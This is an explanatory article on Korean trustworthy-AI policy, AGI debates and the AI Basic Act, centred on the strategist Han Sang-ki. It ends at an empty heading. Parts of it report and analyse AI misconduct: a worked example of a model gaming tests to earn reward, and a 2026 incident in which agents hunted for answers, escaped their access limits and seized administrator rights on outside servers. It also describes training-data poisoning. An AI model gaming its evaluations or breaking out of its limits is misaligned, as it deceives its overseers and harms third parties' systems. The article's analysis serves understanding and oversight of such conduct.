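# Han Sang-ki (한상기) on trustworthy AI and AI safety policy in Korea

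## Who is Han Sang-ki, and what does he mean by trustworthy AI?

Han Sang-ki (한상기, also spelled Han Sang-gi) is a Korean technology strategist who writes in Korean about artificial intelligence, including trustworthy AI and Korean AI policy. Trustworthy AI is AI that people have good reason to rely on because it meets a set of requirements, commonly safety, explainability, transparency, robustness and fairness. Han is CEO of the firm TechFrontier (테크프론티어), according to Korea Economic Daily's *AI Chief Secretary Ha Jung-woo stresses in his book*. The publisher's copy on Librairie Coréenne's bookshop page *AI War 2.0* gives him the title of doctor. His field of study, earlier posts and the outlets for his columns are unconfirmed.

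Han wrote two of his books with Ha Jung-woo, who ran the AI Innovation Center at Naver Cloud, part of the Korean internet company Naver, before becoming the first presidential secretary for AI in the Lee Jae-myung administration. HanbitBiz published the first, *AI War* (360 pages), in 2023. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Battle Among Meta, Google, and Amazon... What About Korea?* lists it under both names. The sequel, *AI War 2.0* (380 pages), came out on June 30, 2025. Both books are mostly about Korea's place in an international contest over AI, though the sequel has a chapter on what people should protect as AI enters daily life.

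Neither book is a reliable guide to what Han himself thinks. The copy on Librairie Coréenne's *AI war* page presents the first book as Ha speaking, and the newspaper report on the second credits every proposal it quotes to Ha. The published extracts are in the first person and do not identify the speaker. Han put his name to both books, which is some reason to think he finds their contents acceptable, but it doesn't show that he holds those views himself.

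He also wrote *AGI의 시대* ("The Age of AGI"), on artificial general intelligence, and *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능* ("Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence"). The second book's date and publisher are unconfirmed, and no text has turned up in which Han sets out his requirements for trustworthy AI or how he would test them. The Korean debate on the subject is much better documented.

### The government's definition

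Park, Cho and Lim (2024), in *A Tough Balancing Act*, date the start of that debate to the mid-2010s. Public bodies issued guidelines, technology companies announced principles of their own, and a series of events made the public more aware of the issue. The main government text from this period is 관계부처 합동's *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략(안)* (2021), a draft "strategy for realizing trustworthy AI" dated May 13, 2021. (관계부처 합동, "relevant ministries jointly," is the byline Korean ministries use on a common document.)

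In it, the ministries define trustworthiness as a core value for putting AI ethics into practice and making users more willing to accept AI. They then describe it as a set of criteria, or requirements, for dealing with the risks and technical limits inside AI systems and preventing harmful side effects as the systems spread. Their two examples of technical limits are opacity and bias. A machine-learning system is opaque because it infers its rule from examples, so there is no written rule to look up. Bias enters with the training data.

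Acceptance is an odd thing to include in a definition, because people may accept a system that does not deserve it or refuse one that does, and a government could raise acceptance with a good advertising campaign. The ministries had an industrial reason to care about it. At a public seminar that November, the science ministry official Yoonkyu Park argued that trust in AI has to come before the growth of the AI industry, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Public Seminar Held on Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Reliability*. The requirements keep the definition from resting on acceptance alone, since a developer can fail them however popular the product is.

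The ministries list safety, explainability, transparency, robustness and fairness as the usual components of trustworthy AI. The list ends in "etc.," so it isn't meant to be complete. The table gives the ordinary technical meaning of each component. The tests and conflicts in the table are common in engineering practice and don't come from the ministries or Han.

| Element | Requirement | One way to test it | A conflict |
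|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The system does not harm people, in normal use or when it fails | Feed it dangerous requests and deliberate faults, and count the harmful results | With fairness: a filter that blocks all talk of a minority stops insults and also silences its members |
| Explainability | A person can learn why the system gave this particular output | Change the factors in the explanation and see whether the output changes | With robustness: an explanation that helps an honest applicant also helps someone gaming the system |
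| Transparency | People know that they are dealing with AI, and what data and methods lie behind it | Compare the developer's disclosures with its internal records | With safety: full disclosure gives attackers a map |
| Robustness | Performance holds up under noisy, unusual or hostile input | Alter the inputs slightly, or attack the system, and measure the drop | With fairness: hardening a model can help some groups more than others |
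| Fairness | The system does not treat some groups worse without justification | Compare error rates across groups | With itself: reasonable measures of fairness can contradict one another |

The last conflict is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict who will repay a loan. Half the applicants in group A would repay, compared with a fifth in group B. In both groups, the model approves 80% of those who would repay and mistakenly approves 20% of those who would not. Out of 100 applicants in group A, it approves 40 who would repay and 10 who would not, so 80% of those approved would repay. Out of 100 in group B, it approves 16 who would repay and 16 who would not, so only half of those approved would repay. As long as repayment rates differ and the model makes both kinds of mistake, no adjustment can equalize both the error rates and the share of approved applicants who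 would repay. Somebody has to decide which measure matters, because "fairness" could refer to either.

### The case of Iruda

The ministries opened their strategy with three incidents that had worried the public. Two were foreign and dated from 2018: a deepfake video of Barack Obama and a "psychopath" AI built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The third involved the Korean chatbot Iruda (이루다) and had happened four months before the strategy.

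Scatter Lab, a Seoul startup, released the chatbot Iruda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old woman at university. Some users tried to draw it into sexual conversation. Others circulated screenshots in which it expressed disgust at lesbians and other minorities. Then customers of another Scatter Lab product, an app that analyzed couples' chat logs, realized that the company had used their private messages to build the bot. Scatter Lab took Iruda offline in January 2021. In April the Personal Information Protection Commission, Korea's data protection regulator, fined the company 103.3 million won. The commission found that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 people. Iruda picked its replies from a pool of roughly 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had written.

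Applying the five elements to these facts shows which problems the list can identify. The list is the government's, so Han should not be held to it.

Fairness and robustness are easy to test. Before releasing Iruda, the company could have asked it the same question about many different groups and compared the answers, or paid testers to provoke it for a week. Either test would probably have exposed the slurs. Safety concerns the effect of the same failure on the person insulted.

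Explainability would have conflicted with privacy in Iruda's case. Because Iruda chose from stored sentences, its developers could in principle have traced any reply to the exact line it came from, which the developers of most modern chatbots cannot do. But that line was a stranger's private message, so explaining the system more fully would have further exposed the people in the data.

On transparency, users knew they were talking to a machine, but the people who had supplied its words did not know they had done so. Scatter Lab pointed to a line in its privacy policy about developing new services, but the commission did not accept that as consent to this use.

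The misuse of personal data, for which the regulator actually fined the company, is not listed separately among the five. It could fit under transparency or the "etc.," but a developer who carefully followed the list could still have built a polite, stable, even-handed Iruda from the same messages.

### Problems outside the five elements

Some passages in *AI War 2.0* raise problems for other parts of the list, though the speaker may be Ha rather than Han. In one, the speaker explains that traditional open source means publishing the code itself, while AI developers who use the term generally release the weights, the file of numbers that training produces, or some part of the code. Executives who miss the difference assume that they can easily build on what is released. The difference also matters for transparency, because a company can publish all of a model's weights and outsiders may still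 be unable to find out whose sentences it was trained on, which was the question with Iruda.

Another passage is about "LLM grooming," the planting of text online so that language models will learn from it. In the Russian example it gives, millions of articles favorable to Russia were put where AI developers would collect them. The speaker concludes that learning from vast amounts of content does not guarantee results that match common human values. On this view, a robustness test that only varies what users type comes too late, because the attack happened before training began.

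The speaker also thinks that people may well become dependent on AI or addicted to it, as some already have with games and social media, and mentions teenagers who avoid other people because of AI or feel more at ease in a romance with it. The five elements give little help with this problem, because a lonely fifteen-year-old might stop seeing friends even if a companion chatbot were safe in each conversation, open about being a machine, hard to provoke and equally kind to everyone.

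The government has since moved in this direction. The preface to *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (관계부처 합동, 2026), Korea's AI ethics principles of August 21, 2026, lists concerns at three levels. For individuals, they are overdependence on AI and the weakening of human autonomy. For society, they are fair payment for data and creative work, changes in jobs, and disinformation that threatens democratic decisions. For humanity, they are the burden on resources and the environment, and the effects on future generations. Most of these are effects of AI's widespread use, and an engineer could not find them by testing a single product. The ministries therefore address the principles to everyone involved with AI and to society as a whole, whereas the tests in the table are mostly a developer's job.

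### How trustworthy AI differs from AI safety

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from AI systems, from ordinary malfunction to catastrophe. Koreans often use the term as if it meant the same as trustworthy AI. In *AI 안전의 개념과 범위* ("Definition and Scope of AI Safety"), a paper from the government-funded Software Policy & Research Institute, 유, 노 and 조 (Yoo, Noh and Cho) complain that people use AI safety, trustworthiness, ethics, robustness and "responsible AI" interchangeably. They wrote after the first international AI safety summit in November 2023 and its successor in Seoul in May 2024, when governments had begun making AI safety policy without defining the term. They treat it as an open question whether safety is purely technical or also includes companies' responsibilities and ethics. Two of the three work at Korea's AI safety institute, the public body that tests advanced models,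 so the answer affects the scope of their own work.

Translation adds to the confusion, because the Korean word 신뢰성 appears as "reliability" in the English headline about the 2021 seminar and as "trustworthy" in the English version of an official guidebook. Engineers use "reliability" more narrowly, to mean that a system performs the same way every time, so a reliable system can still be unfair.

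The 2021 strategy treats safety as one of five components of trustworthy AI, but the work now called AI safety does not fit within that one component. The loan model above may fail on fairness without endangering anyone's life. A model that gives clear, accurate and consistent help to someone making a biological weapon could do well on the other four components and be far more dangerous. Evaluating the loan model takes an auditor with data on the applicants, while evaluating the second model takes specialists who can find out what it is able to do before it is released. *AI War 2.0* adds a third term, security, which usually means defense against deliberate attackers and threats to the state. Its chapter on what people should protect opens under the heading "From AI Safety to Security."

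### From principles to practice

Critics often complain that lists like the government's do not tell developers what to do. An engineer at the bank who is told to "be fair" still does not know which of the two measures to equalize, and an engineer at Scatter Lab could have agreed with all five elements and still released Iruda.

Korean institutions have taken the complaint seriously. Lim, Seo and Kwon's *Evolution of Norms for a Trustworthy AI Society* describes a shift from the ethical declarations of the 2010s to practical guides and codes. The government's own attempt is *2022 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서(안)* (과학기술정보통신부·한국정보통신기술협회, 2022), a draft guidebook from the science ministry and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards body. It follows the stages of building a product, from data through the model and the surrounding system to operation and monitoring. This is a real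 improvement because whoever collected the training data is responsible for checking it, while nobody in particular is responsible for "fairness". At Scatter Lab, that check would have come up before there was any chatbot to test. The TTA also sent an English version to the US standards agency NIST during its consultation on a framework for managing AI risk.

The guidebook is only reference material, however. Developers can choose the parts that suit their circumstances and purpose, and a company in a hurry will choose few. The guidebook also describes the technology as of November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and calls trustworthiness a concept that society has yet to agree on.

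Researchers at Seoul National University want to go further. The Center for Trustworthy AI's *Who We Are* says they aim to develop practical standards for the specific harms of particular AI applications, instead of abstract principles, and plan to turn their findings into quantifiable metrics. Metrics would make it harder to claim compliance without doing the work, but they would not have helped the bank choose between its two measures, because both are already quantifiable.

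No reply from Han to the complaint has been found. The closest is a passage in *AI War* that the bookshop attributes to Ha. The speaker recalls that geneticists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA until they had guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health then issued. AI experts met at the same place in January 2017 and announced 23 principles, and national guidelines followed. The speaker asks whether anyone should check that current AI development follows the existing guidelines, rather than asking for more. He asks the same about privacy rules such as the European Union's data protection regulation, a check that Iruda's developers would have had trouble passing.

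## What does he say about AGI, alignment and catastrophic risk?

No text has turned up in which Han gives his own view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The most likely source is *The Age of AGI*, a 312-page book published on November 29, 2024, but his authorship is unconfirmed. The book's entry on Librairie Coréenne gives an ISBN (9791169213059) but no author, and no catalogue record linking that number to Han has turned up. No interview or review quoting him on the book has turned up either.

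The chapter headings show which questions the book addresses. Researchers had well-known answers to most of them by the end of 2024, but Han may not share those answers.

The publisher describes the book as a balanced introduction, and the headings fit that description. One section covers people who expect AGI soon, the next covers people who don't, and the chapter on danger ends with criticism of the doomsday arguments. The publisher's copy also announces that a being superior to humans is coming, but that copy is meant to sell books. Two of the three parts deal with keeping such systems under control, so Han presumably takes the danger seriously, but this doesn't show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

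### What counts as AGI

Part 1 has a section on frontier models, AGI, ASI and ACI. A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so frontier models exist whether or not anyone has built AGI. ASI, artificial superintelligence, would outdo people at nearly everything. ACI, artificial capable intelligence, is entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's term for systems that can carry out complicated projects with little supervision. Suleyman proposed testing a system by giving it $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million selling goods online within a few months.

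Another section grades AGI by level. The best-known scale at the time came from Google DeepMind researchers, who in November 2023 ranked systems against skilled adults. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The researchers graded narrow and general systems separately, because a chess program can be superhuman at chess and useless for anything else. They put ChatGPT at the lowest general level, "emerging." OpenAI had a different scale, which the press reported in July 2024. It runs from chatbots through reasoners, agents and innovators to AI that can do the work of a whole organization.

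The two scales can rate the same model differently. A system that reasons better than 90% of professionals but cannot run a project for a week would rank high on DeepMind's scale and fairly low on OpenAI's.

The chapter ends with the question of whether GPT-4 passed the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego tried this in 2024 with five-minute chats. Judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. GPT-4 passes if a machine only has to fool judges at least half the time, but not if it has to be taken for a person as often as real people are. Under either standard, the result is little evidence of whether GPT-4 could do a person's job.

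In 2024, those who expected AGI soon relied mostly on the steady gains from adding data and computing power. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that this would not be enough because language models lacked an understanding of the physical world and could not really plan. Progress since then has favored the optimists. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, met President Lee Jae-myung on April 27, 2026 and said AGI could emerge by 2030, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee*. By September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and declared the age of AGI, as 정 (2026) reports in *AGI 향해 질주하는 AI* ("AI Races Toward AGI"). Whether the declaration is right depends on the scale used to measure AGI, but the model can operate a computer and work through long, complex tasks without step-by-step instructions, and the sceptics had doubted much of this.

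### The extinction argument

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm to a whole society or to humanity, including extinction. The chapter on it has sections on warnings from leading researchers and on the extinction debate. The most famous warning of the period, a single sentence published in May 2023, placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

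iNews24's *AI가 답했다 "인간을 없애라"* (2026) ("AI Answered: 'Get Rid of Humans'") retells Hinton's illustration of how the harm could come about. Someone asks an AI to reduce carbon dioxide, and the system looks for subgoals, or steps toward that result. It finds that people cause most emissions and that removing them would be the most complete solution. This can happen without malice if the goal leaves out something everyone took for granted.

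The story needs two more premises to work as an argument. Today's models can recognize that nobody who asks about emissions wants to die, so the first premise is that the system recognizes the intention and acts against it anyway, or has learned a goal that differs from the request. The second is that it can carry out the plan and keep people from stopping it. Critics of the doomsday arguments usually dispute these premises. They also argue that nobody has a sound way to quantify the risk, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does.

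The book also covers two movements that drew opposite conclusions. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of them give very high priority to preventing extinction because extinction would also mean that no future generations could exist. Effective accelerationists want technology to advance as fast as possible and consider delay itself harmful.

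Suppose faster AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, so a two-year pause would lead to two million deaths. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, the pause is still worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.025 percentage points (two million divided by eight billion). An effective altruist would say that any serious safety work would lower the risk by more than that. An accelerationist can answer that nobody is able to measure a change that small, and that a pause might even raise the risk by letting someone careless take the lead. They disagree mostly about whether a pause would work, which can't be determined from this calculation.

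### Alignment and cheating

Part 2 is about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. *AI and the alignment problem*, a set of university lecture slides, lists what the user intends as one of four possible targets. The others are what the user instructs, what the user would want if rational and informed, and what is morally right.

A travel assistant told to "book the cheapest flight to Jeju" could follow the instruction literally and book one that leaves in twenty minutes, which is not what the user intends. If a typhoon is coming on Friday, a better-informed user would not want to fly that day. And if the user is taking a child away in breach of a custody order, the assistant arguably should not book anything. Each step fixes a fault in the one before and gives the machine more room to overrule the person. The book's section on ChatGPT and the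 trolley problem presumably belongs at the moral end of this list. In that thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. People disagree about whether to divert it, so a developer who trains a model to give an answer is picking a side.

The section "AI using cheats" concerns systems that satisfy a goal as stated without doing what the developer intended. Suppose a developer wants a model to write a program that sorts lists, and scores each attempt by the share of ten known tests it passes. The model can currently write a program that actually sorts and passes seven tests, which scores 0.7. It can also write one that only recognizes the ten test lists and prints stored answers, which scores 1.0.

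At first, the model writes the honest program 95% of the time and happens to write the fake 5% of the time, so its average score is 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.715. A common training method strengthens whatever scores above the average and weakens whatever scores below it. The honest program scores 0.015 below the average and the fake scores 0.285 above it, so training makes the fake more common until the model writes little else. The developer sees perfect scores, but the first customer to use the program on a new list gets nonsense.

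Keeping some tests hidden fixes this case, because the fake fails on every list outside the visible tests. This works only as long as the model cannot access the hidden tests.

### What the companies were doing in 2024

The next chapter covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and is now dated. OpenAI's main alignment method was to have people compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict their preferences, and train the main model to produce answers the second model scored highly. The company knew this would get harder once people could no longer judge the answers. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a "superalignment" team, which was to build AI that could help align smarter AI. The team broke up in May 2024 after both its leaders left.

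Anthropic wrote a set of principles, called a constitution, and had its model use them to criticize and revise its own answers. This replaced much of the human rating, and outsiders could read the principles. The company also promised stronger safeguards as its models grew more capable. Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024 that named capability thresholds, such as serious help with cyberattacks, and committed the company to testing regularly for signs that a model was approaching them.

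The chapter ends with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In May 2024 Anthropic reported finding millions of patterns inside Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to recognizable concepts. When researchers strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into almost every answer and described itself as the bridge. The experiment showed that researchers could find a concept inside a model and use it to change the model's behavior. It is much harder to find the patterns for "I am about to cheat" and be sure none were missed.

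Some people in the industry were relaxed about controlling AI in 2024. On August 12, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a forum in Seoul that more capable systems become "in a lot of ways more controllable too," according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI executive expects humans to control AI* (2024). Newer models did follow complicated instructions better than older ones, which gives his claim some support.

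In July 2026, the behavior of OpenAI's own agents in a cybersecurity test gave reason to doubt that this was enough. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running programs, as well as writing text. 최 (2026), in *답안지 훔치고 '가짜 인간' 만들고*, a newspaper column about controlling AI agents, says the AI looked for an outside system likely to hold the answers instead of solving the problems. 윤 and 오 (2026), in *"10년 내 인류 위협" 잇단 경고*, give the details from OpenAI's report. Although nobody had told them to attack anything, the agents got around the limits on their internet access, ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and gained full administrator rights.

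This incident resembles the sorting example, but here the agents could access the hidden tests. It is evidence for one premise of the extinction argument, that a system may pursue a score by means its developers have ruled out. It is weak evidence for the rest of the argument, because the agents were only trying to pass. It also shows a limit of rating answers. A stolen correct answer looks the same as one the agent worked out itself, so someone has to watch how the agent got it.

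윤 and 오 contrast this with a case in which a Chinese-speaking hacking group used agents built on Anthropic's Claude against about 50 organizations. Thirteen of the agents gathered public material on the US government and military on a schedule, even while the operators were away. This was misuse, since people chose the targets and the AI did as they asked, and better alignment with the user's intentions would have made it worse.

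### The Korean debate of autumn 2026

These incidents were part of the background to a public argument about slowing AI down. 정's *통제 이탈·자기개선까지* (2026) ("From Loss of Control to Self-Improvement") describes how people's fears about AI changed. Early worries about generative AI were about false output, bias and deepfakes, but agents could also cause harm through their actions. Another fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI until people can no longer understand or control it.

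전자신문's *AI 속도조절의 필요성과 실현가능성* (2026) ("The Need for Pacing AI, and Its Feasibility") traces the argument to September 12, when Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier." According to iNews24, Hinton told a US congressional briefing in mid-September that the country had perhaps a year to put safeguards in place.

No column, talk or interview by Han on frontier models or loss of control has turned up from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether his view changed. His co-author Ha Jung-woo is now standing vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee. *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"* (서, 2026) reports on the committee's October 1 seminar on pacing, where Ha called safe frontier AI capability a necessity for Korea. Kim Sung-hoon, chief executive of the Korean AI company Upstage, went further, arguing that slowing down at home would lock in the gap with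 the big foreign companies and deepen Korea's dependence on them. Kim argued that Korea should first reach the level of self-improving AI, then consider safeguards and pacing in line with the rest of the world.

Kim is probably right that Korea would gain little by slowing down alone. Its developers are behind the leaders, so a Korean pause would hardly reduce the danger, and all the disadvantage would fall on Korea. This differs from the situation of the leading companies, which commentators often describe as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, although all would prefer that everyone slow down. But Korea's position doesn't justify leaving safeguards until later, because Kim's order of events would give Korea a self-improving system before it had decided how to stop one. Another speaker, Lee Han-ul of the security company AIM Intelligence,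 proposed that Korea build its own capacity to evaluate and control AI models while it pursues international cooperation. Korea could start building that capacity before it has a frontier model.

iNews24's columnist wanted control now, through clear responsibility for developers and cooperation between states. The proposals include a "kill switch" to shut a system down at once and perhaps a regulator like the one for American nuclear plants. A kill switch would help, though the July incident suggests a gap. Shutting off a model stops its next decision, but code that it has already started on someone else's servers may keep running.

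The sharpest dissent came the same day in the magazine Hankyoreh 21. In *인류 파멸이 정녕 걱정되면 당신들 AI 권력부터 나눠라* ("If You Really Fear Humanity's Ruin, Share Your AI Power First"), 이광석 (2026) accepts that the warnings deserve attention but asks who gains from them. A company that frightens customers can profit from the fear if it also sells the safe product. A joint slowdown would cut the leading companies' training costs while their existing products kept selling. Safety rules that those companies write for themselves could shut out startups, open-source developers and Chinese rivals, and might come with an exemption from antitrust law.

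이광석 concedes that whether a danger is real is a separate question from why someone warns of it, and none of these motives shows that the warnings are false. The point about costs even supports pacing, because companies are more likely to keep an agreement that saves them money. The antitrust worry is the hardest to answer. Rivals cannot agree to slow down without some of the coordination that competition law exists to prevent, so much depends on who writes the agreement and who can inspect the companies under it.

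The column's remedy is to use existing controls at once, make companies disclose their training data and the essentials of their models, and put their ownership under public rules. Disclosure of training data would have helped the people whose messages went into Iruda, but it would not have revealed that OpenAI's agents were going to break out of a test. Somebody outside the company has to test the system before release to find that out. The experts in 윤 and 오's report also want such testing, along with emergency stops. 이광석 would have the law compel companies to disclose this information, and independent testers would need much the same legal power to get access to the systems.

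## What has he argued about Korean law, international governance and AI strategy?

The most definite policy position published under Han's name is the national program in *AI War 2.0*, which the publisher's review on Librairie Coréenne credits to both Han and his co-author, Ha Jung-woo. They want Korea to build an AI data center, found a National Superintelligence Research Institute and a Ministry of AI and Digital Innovation, compete for talent, narrow the gap between research and industry, and bring AI into national defense.

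No comment by Han on the AI Basic Act, Korea's general law on AI, has been found, so it is unknown which of the law's duties he supports or would change. His columns on technology companies and national strategy have not been found either.

### What the AI Basic Act requires

The National Assembly passed the Act on December 26, 2024, after merging 19 bills. Five came from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). The government promulgated the Act on January 21, 2025, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Much of the Act supports the industry. In announcing the vote, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) listed support for research, training data and data centers alongside the new rules. An amendment that took effect the same day as the Act mostly added more such support and left the main duties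 unchanged.

The duties fall on companies that develop AI or build it into their products and services. They apply when a company provides generative, high-impact or high-performance AI, as Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026) explains.

A company must tell users beforehand that a product runs on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. It must also label the output, with a clear notice on anything people could mistake for reality. Someone who uses the product to fake a video of a politician, crops out the label and posts it counts as a user and has no duties under the Act, though other laws, such as the election law, may still apply.

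High-impact AI can seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights in one of the fields the Act lists, among them energy, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring and lending. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, also lists the assessment of students from early childhood through secondary school. A system that grades university students falls outside that entry, though the last entry lets the government add fields by decree.

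A company that provides high-impact AI must plan for its risks, explain its results as far as is technically possible, protect users, have people supervise the system and keep records of these measures. It must also try to assess the effect on basic rights in advance.

In *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향*, 전수봉 (2025) reported for a free-market think tank that companies worried the high-impact category was vague and might apply very widely. The science ministry has since read it narrowly, giving weight to whether a person takes part in the final decision. A bank could have an employee approve each of its loan model's recommendations and then argue that the model is not high-impact, though applicants would be no better off if the employee agreed with the model every time.

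The third category, high-performance AI, is meant for frontier models. The presidential decree that fills in the Act's details sets the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations during training. The model must also use the most advanced technology and pose a serious, widespread risk. Its developer must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, watch for accidents and report to the ministry.

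A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the threshold. When the Act took effect, the ministry knew of no model anywhere that met all the conditions.

Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer knows the figure before anyone tests the model, but it tracks cost better than danger. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers and get much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computing. The small model would stay below the threshold however dangerous it was, and the decree's extra conditions wouldn't bring it into the category because they can only remove models from it.

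### Fines and testing

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. A company can be fined for failing to tell users about the AI, for ignoring an order from the ministry, or, if it is a large foreign company, for failing to appoint a representative in Korea. A company that neglects a risk plan is fined only if it also ignores an order to fix the problem. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, warns American companies about the new compliance requirements.

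Scatter Lab's privacy fine over Iruda was more than three times the maximum fine under the Act. The Act's high-impact duties probably would not have applied to Iruda anyway, because companionship is not one of the fields the Act lists.

Chung (2026) notes in *Korea Introduces AI Basic Act to Promote Innovation and Trustworthy AI Governance* that there is also a one-year grace period. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least that long, so the first could come in late January 2027.

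The Act also gives Korea's AI safety institute a legal basis. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol promised to found the institute, and it opened that November. In *AI Safety Research Director*, a January 2025 interview in Asia Business Daily, the institute's head, Kim Myung-joo, worried about people with no hacking skills using AI to create malware, and about chatbots whose bias depends on the language of the question. Kim planned to develop a risk management system with LG, Naver, Kakao and others.

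However, the Act does not require companies to hand over unreleased models. The institute therefore depends on their cooperation, which is probably easier to get from LG than from a developer in California.

### Two outside assessments

Sejin Kim and Hodan Omaar give the Act a mixed review in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that usually favors light regulation. They describe Korea as the first country to combine AI strategy, industrial promotion and regulation in one law. They think other countries could copy the promotion part, which supports data, industrial clusters and talent. They object to the broad definition of AI, the rigid rules on research and the priority for small companies, which they say could keep Korean companies from reaching the scale they need to compete.

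They also argue that the computing threshold, the labels and the high-impact rules produce paperwork instead of accountability. This is largely right about the high-impact rules. A bank could write every plan the Act requires and still turn away people who would have repaid their loans, because those duties don't limit the model's errors. The records are still useful, because anyone investigating a failure needs to know how the company tested the system and who was supervising it. Requiring companies to publish error rates would address the complaint better than dropping the paperwork.

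ITIF wants the National Assembly to begin by revising the Act's structure. The Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, puts more weight on implementation problems in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) and argues that further steps could make the law more effective. The government can change the computing threshold by decree and the ministry can rewrite its guidance, but only the Assembly can raise the maximum fine or give the safety institute a right of access. Better implementation would not be enough, because the low maximum fine and the institute's lack of a right of access are the Act's two weakest points.

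Before the law took effect, Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a growing view that debate on amendments should begin at once, because lawmakers had written the Act before anyone fully understood how fast the technology would move or how each industry would use it.

### International governance

Part 3 of *The Age of AGI*, a book not confirmed to be Han's, covers what governments and companies had done by late 2024 to control advanced AI. The table lists the best-known measures under its headings and what happened to them.

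| Measure | What it did | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process | Produced principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023 | Developers began publishing reports on how they follow the code in 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Banned some uses of AI and set duties for others according to risk | The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 |
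| Bletchley Declaration | Committed 28 countries, including Korea, the US and China, and the EU to work together on the risks of frontier AI in November 2023 | Britain renamed its AI safety institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 |
| Biden's executive order | Made developers tell the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results | Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
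| Canada's AI bill | Would have regulated "high-impact" systems | It lapsed in January 2025 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Brought Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI together to share safety research in July 2023 | Amazon and Meta joined in 2024 |

The European delay came through an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The threshold for high-performance AI in Korean law is the same number as in the US order that Trump revoked.

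None of the headings in Part 3 mentions Korea or the Seoul summit, though the book may cover the summit under the heading on Bletchley, the first meeting in the series. Korea had its greatest influence at Seoul. It co-hosted the summit with Britain, and 16 companies, including Naver and Samsung Electronics, promised to define an intolerable level of risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The promises were voluntary, but they covered American, European, Middle Eastern and Chinese developers, which no single country's law could do.

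In a heading, *AI War 2.0* describes the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, as choosing faster competition over safety. In a review on Librairie Coréenne, the publisher calls the weakening of AI safety after Paris paradoxical, presumably because AI was becoming more capable. The heading is fair, since the organizers replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's name and the EU used the occasion to announce an investment drive that the publisher puts at 300 trillion won.

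In one passage the speaker, who may be Ha or Han, discusses the release of Claude 4 that May. Anthropic had activated ASL-3, a stricter level of safeguards meant mainly to keep people from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a trial where people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, plans made with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as plans made without it. The speaker concludes that the risk had become an actual threat, and that calls may grow for governments or international organizations, rather than companies, to manage how people use such models.

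The first conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution and had not established that the model crossed its danger threshold. The case for outside control doesn't depend on that conclusion, because a company judging whether its own product is too dangerous to sell has an obvious reason to decide that it isn't. The book predicts calls for public control, but it shouldn't be read as a plea for regulation, since in another passage the speaker finds the Biden administration's rules somewhat strict.

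### Should Korea build its own models?

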